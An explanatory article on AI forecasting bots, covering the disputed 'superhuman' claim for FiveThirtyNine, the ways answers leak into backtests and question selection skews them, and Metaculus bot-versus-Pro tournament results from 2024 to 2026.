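Because the Center had put the bot online, its critics could test it. One of them asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, and the bot gave a probability of 35%. It gave 30% for both 2040 and 2050. The probability for 2040 can't be lower than the one for 2030, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Someone suggested in the bot's defence that new treaties or a shortage of material might make a bomb less likely in the 2030s, but the forecast for 2040 also covers the years before 2030.

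Incoherence of this kind always adds to a forecaster's error. If the bot had answered 32.5% to both of the first two questions, its total squared error would have been smaller whatever Iran did. The improvement would be only about 0.001 if Iran gets the bomb before 2030 or does not get it before 2040, and 0.05 if Iran gets it in the 2030s. The Iran answers are therefore embarrassing, but their inconsistency adds little error. They mostly suggest that the bot was not working from any estimate of how the risk builds up over time.

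Other answers were worse:

- Alexander asked whether Próspera, a privately run settlement in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027. The bot said 35%, which he found reasonable, though it had never looked up the current population. It also said 35% to a population of 100,000 in 2028.
- It gave Joe Biden a 55% chance of still being president in October 2025, after a long discussion of his age. He had dropped out of the election by then, and his term was due to end in January.
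- It gave 15% to an NBA final between two teams from California. All the Californian teams play in the Western Conference, and the final is between the winner of the West and the winner of the East.
- One user put what was basically the same question to it in different words and got answers between 10% and 78%.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that the bot had treated his Biden question as a more familiar one, whether Biden was too old to remain president. A lack of recent news did not fully explain the answer, because when Alexander asked about October 2029 instead, the bot's answer included the fact that Biden had dropped out.

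Examples like these come from people who were looking for failures, and a forecaster can give a few absurd answers and still do well on average. One sceptical user tested the bot more systematically. On 16 September 2024 he recorded its answers to five questions from Manifold and five from Metaculus, alongside that day's human forecasts. Most of the questions were due to resolve within about two weeks, and the outcomes are now known.

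| Question | Humans | FiveThirtyNine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter reaches the age of 100 | 95% | 35% | Yes |
| The US central bank cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September | 52% | 15% | Yes |
| Congress impeaches Biden during his term | 1.4% | 7% | No |
| Manchester City lead the Premier League on 1 October | 82% | 85% | No |
| JD Vance and Tim Walz shake hands at their debate | 83% | 65% | Yes |
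| The dollar reaches 0.935 euros before October | 1% | 65% | No |
| The US declares a health emergency over mpox before October | 5% | 20% | No |
| Fighting with China kills American, Taiwanese, Philippine or Japanese troops, or theirs kills Chinese troops, before October | 1% | 30% | No |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becomes law before October | 50% | 75% | No |
| Russia bans YouTube completely before October | 2% | 60% | No |
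| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.347 | |

The humans did better on all ten, and the bot did worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. This live test was small and hard for the bot, which Phan and colleagues had warned did poorly on events that were about to resolve. But missing the latest news doesn't explain all of its mistakes. Two weeks before Carter's birthday, the user told the bot the date and that Carter was alive, and it still gave him only a 35% chance of reaching the birthday.

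The same user also tested whether the news search contributed anything by giving the bot's prompt to ChatGPT without any articles. When he asked whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030, ChatGPT's estimate was 20% and FiveThirtyNine's was 18%. For a Chinese moon landing before 2050, the estimates were 70% and 85%, but ChatGPT also produced 85% when he replaced the bot's prompt with a simple request for a detailed analysis. Two questions are far too few to judge by, but if the pattern were general, FiveThirtyNine would be little better than plain GPT-4o without a search.

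### The authors' defence

Phan and colleagues qualified their superhuman claim in the announcement, calling the bot "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways". They wrote that it would answer even an invalid question, that it had no information about events no article had covered, and that its probabilities were "not always completely consistent", which they said was also true of prediction markets.

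FiveThirtyNine's developers compared their use of "superhuman" with its use for image recognition. Researchers call programs superhuman at ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs to classify, even though someone can fool them into absurd mistakes by slightly altering a picture. In the same way, the developers argued, a forecaster could be superhuman on average and still give silly answers about basketball.

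This is a fair answer to the list of odd forecasts, and it would be a good one if the average held up. But it doesn't address the rerun, where the average was well below the crowd's. The basketball question also isn't really comparable to a doctored photograph, since the user typed an ordinary question of the kind the bot invited.

One of the report's authors replied that he had screened for leakage more rigorously than the critics assumed. Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman" in the comments on Manifold. The LessWrong version of the post is somewhat milder than the one on the Center's website. It introduces FiveThirtyNine only as "an AI forecasting bot". The original says that crowds are superhuman and so is the bot, while the LessWrong version says that the bot is superhuman "in a similar sense", though its limitations section keeps the stronger wording. Both versions give the same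 test results.

Some readers wanted more than that, and quickly. One complained that Hendrycks had not taken down the Twitter thread despite ample opportunity, and feared that the episode would damage the reputation of AI safety research. Another thought that nobody should have to change their mind within a day, and that a week or two was a reasonable time for a first response. He added that the forum's scrutiny had worked better and faster than peer review usually does. A third replied that under peer review the public would never have seen the claim.

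### The critics' own record

The critics had interests of their own at stake. FutureSearch had declared its commercial interest, Halawi had a rival system, and Metaculus ran a tournament for bots as well as the platform whose crowd the Center claimed to have matched.

FutureSearch also made a mistake. The technical report says that the team sampled five forecasts for each question and averaged its measures across them. FutureSearch took these to be the forecasts of five random Metaculus users, which would have meant that the bot had matched only the average individual, not the crowd. A reader named Neel suggested that the five forecasts came from the language model, since Metaculus already provides a crowd forecast. FutureSearch agreed and removed the claim on 12 September, the day it published the critique. Another reader agreed with the correction but found the report "very ambiguously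 written", and at least one other person had read it the same way as FutureSearch. FutureSearch's other objections did not depend on this one.

### What became of the claim

Manifold opened a market on whether anyone would find "substantive issues" with the Center's claim before 2025. It soon drew heavy trading by the site's standards, and traders were confident that the answer was yes. Metaculus wrote later in September that the Center's methodology was "highly contested" and that Silver's scepticism was still warranted. Alexander titled his account "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet", but he gave the Center credit because FiveThirtyNine was, as far as he knew, the first high-quality AI forecaster that the public could use for free.

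To settle the matter, a member of the Metaculus team invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in the site's live tournament and said Metaculus would pay for the computing. Judging by everyone's attempts so far, the staff member doubted that a bot with a single prompt could compete, but said he would love to be wrong. It is unclear whether the Center accepted. One of Metaculus' own entries, which combined GPT-4o with a single prompt and a news search much like FiveThirtyNine, gives some idea of how such a bot might have fared. On 22 September it ranked 13th among the bots, or 6th once Metaculus gave less weight to overlapping questions.

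The Center did not withdraw its announcement. In June 2026 the page on its website was still titled "Superhuman Automated Forecasting" and included the 87.7% accuracy figure.

In July 2026 Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its questions. Those results come from much newer models, so they don't validate the 2024 test, but they suggest that Silver's estimate of 15 or 20 years may also have been a poor forecast.

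## How leaked answers and question choice distort tests on past events

FiveThirtyNine's critics found a few leaked answers by hand. Later researchers measured how common such leaks are in backtests and how much they improve scores. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the main ways answers leak. A model's training data can run past its stated cutoff. A search engine can return later news, or its ranking of old articles can reflect later events. Even the presence of a question in the test can reveal its answer. They add that a backtest without leaks can still mislead because of the questions in it. They showed that these flaws could have inflated published results, but did not prove that they had.

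### Training data from after the cutoff

Companies state a knowledge cutoff to warn users that later information may be missing, but they do not guarantee that the training data contains none. The date may cover only the main body of training text and not user feedback collected afterwards. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The reply was that there was no public record of a meeting, which fits the model's official cutoff of October 2023. When they gave the cutoff as November in the prompt, the reply gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that the model was trained on later information but does not prove it, because newspapers had discussed in October whether the two might meet in November, and the exact day could have been a guess.

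Some researchers have tried to backtest models on older events by telling them to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

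The later questions might have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions from after both cutoffs, so greater general skill doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions.

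Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it relied on leaked answers. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events once they had the instruction, and 98.8% of their written reasoning was clean. But their unexplained advantage on the older questions was larger than the other models', at 0.097 compared with 0.067.

A model can benefit from leaked information without remembering the answer outright. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a leak moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose that without a leak, a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the model gives 70% and the squared error falls by three quarters,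 to 0.09. The benefit is largest for surprising outcomes, since forecasts on easy questions have little error to remove even without a leak.

To test the effect of leaked answers, researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's text included news-style documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other's had those outcomes removed. One document stating the outcome improved the score on a question by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. On questions with no such documents, the copies did about equally well. For comparison, the Berkeley system of 2024 trailed the crowd by 0.03.

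The usual check for such leaks is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie show that it doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the answers could be in the training data. Relative to the crowd, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by 0.044 to 0.061. Models have fresher background information about events close to their cutoff, and the check can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage. Some of the 52% that Li and colleagues found may come from the same advantage.

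ForecastBench keeps an archive of forecasts made live, which provide a cleaner comparison. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with live ones from two older OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This suggests leakage, although only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 and three other models with models from other companies, none of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff.

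### Search engines and hindsight

Like Hsieh and colleagues, many developers rely on a search engine's date filter to keep later news out of a backtest. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected roughly 100 pages per question from Google and about 90 from DuckDuckGo, using each question's opening date as the cutoff. A language model then graded how much each page revealed. On a sample of 134 pages, it gave exactly the same grade as human reviewers 76% of the time.

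About a third of the pages contained some later information. Google returned at least one page with strong evidence about the outcome for 71% of questions, and at least one page that stated the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The leaks came about in four ways:

- Website owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023.
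- Old articles carry links to new ones. Beside a 2016 article, a list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch of December 2023, which answered a question about whether there would be one.
- Dates on pages are wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Silence can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had not been one by 2024.

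Leaks were more common for older questions, presumably because website owners had had more time to update the pages. Later information appeared on 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 and 27% of those for questions from 2025.

To measure how leaks affect scores, the team gave an open OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only the strongly leaking pages (lower is better). A model would gain less in an ordinary backtest, because the team had chosen questions for which Google returned the answer and had removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside it. The experiment shows how much a model can gain from reading a leak, but it doesn't measure how often models read one.

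Other search tools may leak less. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater and estimates, from a hand-checked sample, that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained later information. If leaks were independent at that rate, a bot that read 50 results for one question would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the real chance lower.

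Search can make leakage worse. In a stock-ranking test in *TEMPO* (2026), a model told only to ignore later events had a leakage rate of 5.4%. When it instead searched financial news through a strict date filter, the rate was 9.8%.

Even if every page dates from before the limit, a modern search engine's ranking of those pages can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominent in the results, although most of the world had not yet heard of it. A search for "Yamal" among pages from early 2022 brought up a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then 14 years old and now a famous footballer. An obscure article that correctly predicted a crisis may likewise rank above many that predicted calm, because people later linked to it. A bot that reads only the top results would see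 the correct prediction and miss the wrong ones. Paleka and colleagues offer these searches as likely examples of hindsight, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of such rankings on forecasting scores.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose a website posted 100 questions in 2024, each about whether some event would happen before 2040. Each event has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline and a 10% chance by 2026. In 2026, a researcher collects the questions that have resolved. About ten events have happened, and the website has recorded a yes for each. The rest of the questions are still open, because nobody can record a no until 2040.

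The researcher's test therefore has ten questions, and the answer to all of them is yes. A forecaster who gives each event its correct 30% chance scores 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. One who has noticed the pattern answers 100% every time and scores 0. Slightly less than 100% would be safer, because a website can resolve a question by mistake, and some events become impossible before the deadline. In 2021, for example, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If that question is in a test from 2025, the answer has to be no, because it could only have been resolved that early by her death.

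Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset revealed their answers in this way, including one about a civil war in Sudan before 2036. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. A system that switched from 50% to the right answer on all of these questions would improve its average score by about 0.01 on Halawi's dataset and 0.025 on Tao's. The human forecasters could not have benefited from this flaw, because they forecast while the questions were open. Halawi's system lost to the crowd, so correcting for the flaw could only strengthen that result, but an improvement of 0.025 is large enough to make a weaker system appear to tie with the crowd.

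The remedy is to include only questions that would be settled by now whatever the answer. In the example, that means leaving out all 100 questions until 2040.

Questions that a language model generates from news articles about past events can reveal their answers more directly. One such question, from Dai and colleagues' Daily Oracle benchmark, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes.

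Paleka and colleagues measured how much such clues help by training a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions and testing it on later ones without any news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On Metaculus questions, the same method got only 55%. Developers can add versions of the questions altered so that the answer is no, but many of these are as oddly specific as the originals.

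### How the choice of questions changes the result

A question set with no leaked answers can still favour the bot or hide its weaknesses. Easy questions make different forecasters look alike. If a bot trails the crowd by 0.03 on uncertain questions, but 80% of the test questions are near-certain and both score about 0 on them, the overall gap is 0.006.

How Alur and colleagues' system compared with the market depended on the choice of questions. On 76 questions that ForecastBench had taken from prediction markets, the system scored 0.085 without seeing market prices, and the prices scored 0.096 (lower is better). The researchers then built a harder set of 322 questions from busier markets on politics, economics and technology. Across 1,610 forecasts on that set, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A developer who had reported only the ForecastBench results could have claimed to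 beat the market.

Filtering out low-traffic questions avoids a weak human baseline, but it also discards many sensible questions that closed before they attracted attention. In the second half of 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. The questions that remain will often still be short-term, because a backtest can only use events between a model's cutoff and the present. Companies now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, which shortens that period. Success at forecasting a few weeks ahead may not carry over to forecasting years ahead.

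Other filters depend on the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the Hindcast benchmark keeps only Polymarket questions on which Reddit posts had strongly supported the side that later won. This removes upsets, so a forecaster who follows popular opinion too confidently will do well.

The number of questions can also be misleading, because many outcomes depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every event in the test has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if it lands tails, every event has a one-third chance. The honest forecast beforehand is 50% on everything, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who bets on heads and always says 67% can expect a score of 0.222 if the coin lands heads and 0.333 if it lands tails. The average, 0.278, is worse than the honest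 forecaster's 0.25, but on a long test the bet still wins half the time. If some systems bet on heads and others on tails, one of them will probably rank first.

Real questions about American policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election in much the same way. This can happen without anyone gambling deliberately. If a developer tries many versions of a bot on one period and reports the best, that version may just have been overconfident in the right direction. It is less likely to stay lucky when tested on several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

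A bot can also match the crowd by copying it. When people have been forecasting a question in public for months, their estimates may be in the model's training data or in the articles it finds. Alur and colleagues found that the score of a language model without search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 when they showed it the market price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better to repeat it unchanged. Live tests can hide the human forecasts, but for backtests Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the past crowd forecast and measuring how much each one improves on that forecast.

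### Why developers still use backtests

Backtests are quick and large, so developers can rerun the same questions after changing a prompt, a search tool or the underlying model, instead of waiting months to learn whether the change helped. In a live test, systems that enter at different times face different questions. A backtest can help developers choose between two versions of a bot even if both scores are too good, provided that the versions benefit equally from the test's flaws. They may not, since a version that searches more may also find more leaks. The bot builders studied in *Programming Prescience* (2026) raised the problem of leaked information themselves.

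Wang and colleagues built their backtest, FABench, for this kind of work, and developers can use its findings straight away. The researchers tested eight models, with and without search, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. All eight did better with search. On the questions it answered, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from 0.209 without search to 0.173 with it (converted from the index they report). The researchers could also trace individual mistakes, such as several models relying on a launch date circulating on social media rather than a newer official statement. On 76 questions, the models' average score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search.

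### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct protection against search leaks is a frozen archive. *FutureSim* (2026) turned off web search and used an archive of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources, giving bots only those published up to the simulated date. Such an archive keeps out updated pages, but bots can't read anything that nobody saved. The way saved pages are ranked can also leak later information. FutureSearch built a backtest from pages it had saved before the questions resolved, but ranked them using live Google results, and acknowledged that this could let hindsight in.

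FABench avoids that problem by ranking its archive only with word statistics from documents that predate the forecast. The archive holds about 20.1 million news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. It is weakest on technology, health and culture, where the decisive information is often on the website of a company or regulator.

To fill these gaps, Wang and colleagues added web search and had a language model screen each page for later information, without giving it the question. In a rival benchmark, Agentic Time Machine, the screening model is given both question and answer, and it withheld a legitimate prediction about an award nomination because the prediction had come true. FABench's screener withheld 16% of pages, including some harmless ones with unclear dates. When the researchers rechecked 3,087 decisions more carefully, they found 14 pages that had passed despite revealing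 later events. Hindsight could still affect which pages the search engine returns, because it could influence the rankings. Any effect is probably small, because Astra scored 0.180 with the archive alone, close to its 0.173 with web search added.

Limiting search to an archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A model can't have trained on anything published after its release unless the company updated it later, but testing only on events after that date leaves few resolved questions for the newest models. Wang and colleagues relied on stated training cutoffs instead, and most of their models came out after 1 July. They argue that none had memorised the outcomes, because the best scored only about 0.20 without search. That score rules out wholesale memorisation, but partial memory could still have contributed to it. This uncertainty matters for their most striking result, that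 the best three models scored slightly better than Polymarket's prices on the 54 questions with a market price. The sample is also small, and the team wrote some of the benchmark's questions knowing the outcomes.

Developers have also tried to stop models from using information from after a cutoff date. The training method in *TEMPO* reduced measured leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks the date of each claim in a model's explanation and has the model rewrite forecasts that rely on later information. This removes leaks that appear in the explanation, but Li and colleagues found that later information can influence a forecast even when the explanation shows no sign of it.

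Zhang and Stadie propose estimating the leakage and subtracting its effect. This requires an outside reference, such as a similar model known to be free of leaks, or a precisely known cutoff at which to look for a sudden change. Their main tests across companies could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so a backtest could pass them and still contain enough leakage to hide a deficit as small as the Berkeley system's 0.03.

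## Bots against professional forecasters on live Metaculus questions, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus' bot tournaments avoid these leaks because their questions are live. The series began as AI Benchmarking and took the name FutureEval in February 2026. It mainly compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten Pro forecasters. The Pros won three of the first four matches by a clear margin. In 2026 their lead shrank to about one point in spring and a quarter of a point in summer, too little to distinguish from chance.

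### How the contest works

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released a new question every two hours. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each one and could search the internet. More than half of the questions asked for a yes-or-no probability, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. Others asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, and the rest were multiple choice.

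The Pros answer about a third of the questions, which Metaculus picks at random apart from some adjustments for scheduling. In spring they had three days for each question. They can read and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots see none of this. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of the three days, so both teams have access to the same news. Bots can still use human forecasts from elsewhere. When Metaculus surveyed 19 makers of prize-winning bots in mid-2025, seven said they checked for forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets.

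Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. If it ranked the bots on the shared questions, it would pick bots that had been lucky on those questions, and the team would look better than it is. In spring this rule excluded a bot named cassi, which did better on the shared questions than seven of the ten bots on the team. Some luck may carry over anyway, because both sets of questions cover the same months and one event can affect questions in both.

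On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On a numeric question, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of values, and the team's forecast is the average of those distributions. A head-to-head score then compares the two teams' forecasts. For example, if the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots score about −20 if they gave it 49% and about −1.2 if they gave it 59.3%. Metaculus averages these scores over all the shared questions and uses their spread to calculate a 95% interval.

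Metaculus does not require bots to update their forecasts, and all the spring questions resolved by the end of May. The contest therefore tests short-range forecasts made at a single moment, not the ability to update them as events develop.

### Six matches in two years

The two teams usually share about 100 questions, of which 93 counted in the second quarter of 2025 and 99 in spring 2026. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the teams were equally good.

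| Match | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 |

(For spring, Metaculus published the one-sided value, 0.247, which is half as large. The summer interval is a calculation from the published average and p-value.)

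During the first year the bots seemed to fall further behind, even though AI companies were releasing better models. One of Metaculus's two explanations was that it had introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, which were hard for bots. In the second quarter they scored −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones, compared with −14.8 on yes-or-no questions. If the figures are taken at face value, this can't fully explain the decline, because −14.8 is still worse than either result from 2024, when all the questions were yes-or-no.

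The other explanation was that the Pros had improved. They had practised as a team and had better AI tools for their research, so this comparison is between bots and AI-assisted humans. The Pros whom Metaculus asked said that working together and borrowing each other's methods had helped more than the tools.

There is some evidence that the bots were improving too. Metaculus kept entering a simple bot that ran on GPT-4o, and it fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, then 44th of 45, then 82nd of 96. If that bot stayed about as good, its competitors must have improved. But it is an imperfect measure, since Metaculus changed the bot's news source and parts of its prompt, and a similar bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and down without a clear pattern. The gap between the bot team and the professional team may also have stayed the same, since a constant true score of −15 would fit inside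 all four of the first year's intervals.

The table skips from mid-2025 to 2026. Metaculus held a tournament with 134 bots in fall 2025 but published no match against Pros for that season. Its spring 2026 report compares the new result with the second quarter of 2025 and gives no reason for the missing match. Around the same time, the series switched from quarterly contests to seasons of about four months.

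Because of the gap, nobody can tell whether the bots caught up steadily or all at once, but it is much clearer that they did catch up. Their score rose by almost 19 points, about four standard errors, and the two intervals do not overlap. A different mix of questions doesn't explain the rise. If the bots had repeated their mid-2025 scores on each type of question, they would have scored about −19 on the spring mix.

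This was faster than Metaculus had expected. In February 2026, during the spring tournament, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. It extended a straight line through the scores of successive models, each running in a simple bot with a standard prompt. The best of these was about 16 points behind the Pros. The bot team had better scaffolds and combined ten forecasts, which probably explains part of the difference.

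### Spring 2026 in detail

In September, Wilson (2026) published the spring results for Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so this looks like strong evidence that the Pros were better.

A team can win most questions just by being more confident and still have the worse score, as Boris did when he beat Anna on four questions out of five. The Pros were far less overconfident than Boris, since they came out slightly ahead overall, but many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'.

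Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The best bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, came 10th and 11th, just ahead of the last Pro. The Pros' lead was smaller than this ranking suggests, which uses total scores. Those put bots at a disadvantage for each question they didn't answer. GreeneiBot2 answered 94 of the 99 questions and averaged 20.49 points per question, almost the same as the ninth Pro's 20.57. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the Pros, at 23.16, but it answered only 71 questions, and the interval around its average runs from 11 to 35.

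The bots did better as a team than individually. A likely reason is that they worked separately, so their forecasts contained more individual error for the median to remove than the Pros' forecasts did. The Pros could read each other's forecasts, so each already benefited from the group's thinking before Metaculus combined them.

The results also differed by question type:

| Question type | Bot team, Q2 2025 | Bot team, spring 2026 |
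|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.47 |

The samples are small, and spring had only nine multiple-choice questions. Still, the near-tie depends partly on the numeric questions, since the bots averaged about −2.8 on the other 72 questions.

Two features of the Metaculus website help bots on numeric questions. First, Metaculus rejects any forecast that puts almost no probability inside the permitted range, so bots escape the penalty for their very worst answers. (The form that humans use doesn't let them make such forecasts.) Second, some questions ask about quantities that only come in whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. If Metaculus sets up such a question as though any decimal were possible, a bot can gain points just by putting all its probability on the whole numbers. People can't easily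 do the same because they have to draw the distribution by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converts these questions to a different format when it finds them, but any that it missed would have inflated the bots' scores.

Another possible worry is that the spring questions were easy. The width of the intervals implies that the score on a single question typically varied by about 42 points in mid-2025 but only 18 in spring 2026, so the two teams' forecasts had become much more similar. That could happen either because the bots had become as good as the Pros or because the answers were obvious enough for both to agree.

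### What changed in the summer

The summer results make the second possibility less likely. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the Pros had won by 0.26 points. The interval was nearly twice as wide as in spring, so if both teams answered about the usual 100 questions, they disagreed considerably more than before. The average difference in their scores was still close to zero.

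Individual bots ranked higher than they had in spring. Four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, down from nine, and Pros took six of the top ten places, also down from nine. Individual rankings are noisy, as Metaculus had warned in spring, and comparing more forecasters makes it more likely that some will rank too high or too low by luck. The team score did not change significantly (p = 0.784).

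### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A difference is not significant when chance alone could easily have produced it. The one-sided p-value of 0.247 in spring means that if the teams were equally good, the Pros would still win by at least 1.25 points in about one match in four. It does not mean there is a 25% chance that the teams are equal.

The interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is more useful. It is consistent with anything from a true lead of almost five points for the Pros to one of about two points for the bots. Five points is roughly the gap between the first and tenth bots in the whole spring tournament, which averaged 18.9 and 13.9. Metaculus cautioned that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

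The bots' score of −8.9 in the fourth quarter of 2024 was also not significantly different from zero, but that did not mean they were as good as the professionals. They lost the next two matches by 18 and 20 points.

The result of an equivalence test, like the one Schoenegger and colleagues ran on their 12 chatbots, would depend on the margin. The spring interval would just fit within a margin of five points, but not within a margin of three.

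The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is wider. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining the results gives an estimate of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many questions. The two results rule out defeats like those of 2025, but they do not show that the bots have fully caught up, and they provide no evidence that the bots are better than the Pros.

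### What separated good bots from poor ones

In the first year, a bot's performance depended mainly on its language model. Alongside the outside entrants, Metaculus ran dozens of its own bots, which shared a prompt and differed mostly in their model. Each bot searched for news once, read a prompt of about 30 lines, made five forecasts and combined them. The prompt included instructions to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changed, and a scenario for each answer, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

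The best of these simple bots came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments. In the second quarter of 2025, one running on OpenAI's o3 scored 5,131 points, second only to Panshul42 with 5,899, and the difference could have been due to chance. Panshul42 had a much more elaborate scaffold, which produced one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, then combined forecasts from several models. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold.

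One exception was TomL2bot, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 3,288, compared with 1,535 for the Metaculus bot that ran on the same model. Its maker, a former Metaculus employee who had written the original prompts for the in-house bots, concentrated on the final prompt and capped the bot's probabilities so that none came close to 0% or 100%. The uncertainty intervals for the two scores overlapped, so some of the lead may have been luck.

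By fall 2025 most bot makers were using leading models, and the scaffold began to matter more. The best Metaculus bot with the standard set-up fell to 14th of 134 that season and to 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In fall 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Model improvements were raising scores by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was equivalent to about nine months of model progress.

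That estimate is probably too high, because the top five out of a large field will include some bots that were lucky, while the simple bot they were compared with was not picked for its score. In the spring ranking, some of the apparent benefit of a scaffold may come from a newer model. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season, and the best of them ran on GPT-5.1, whereas outside entrants could switch to newer models as they came out. Nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4.

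Among the simple bots, more reasoning helped. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard setting and a higher one that lets a model reason longer before it answers, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.56 points at the standard setting and 11.32 at the higher one. These are not eight independent results, because all the bots answered the same questions. A year earlier the results were mixed, and o3 did worse with more reasoning.

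Search seems to matter, but the choice of search company doesn't. In spring, Metaculus tested DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first at 3.47 points and the news service AskNews second at 3.23, a difference well within the margins of error. Using several sources may help more than picking a particular one. In the fall 2025 survey of 39 bot makers, prize winners used 1.75 sources on average and the others used one, although people who add sources may also take more care with everything else.

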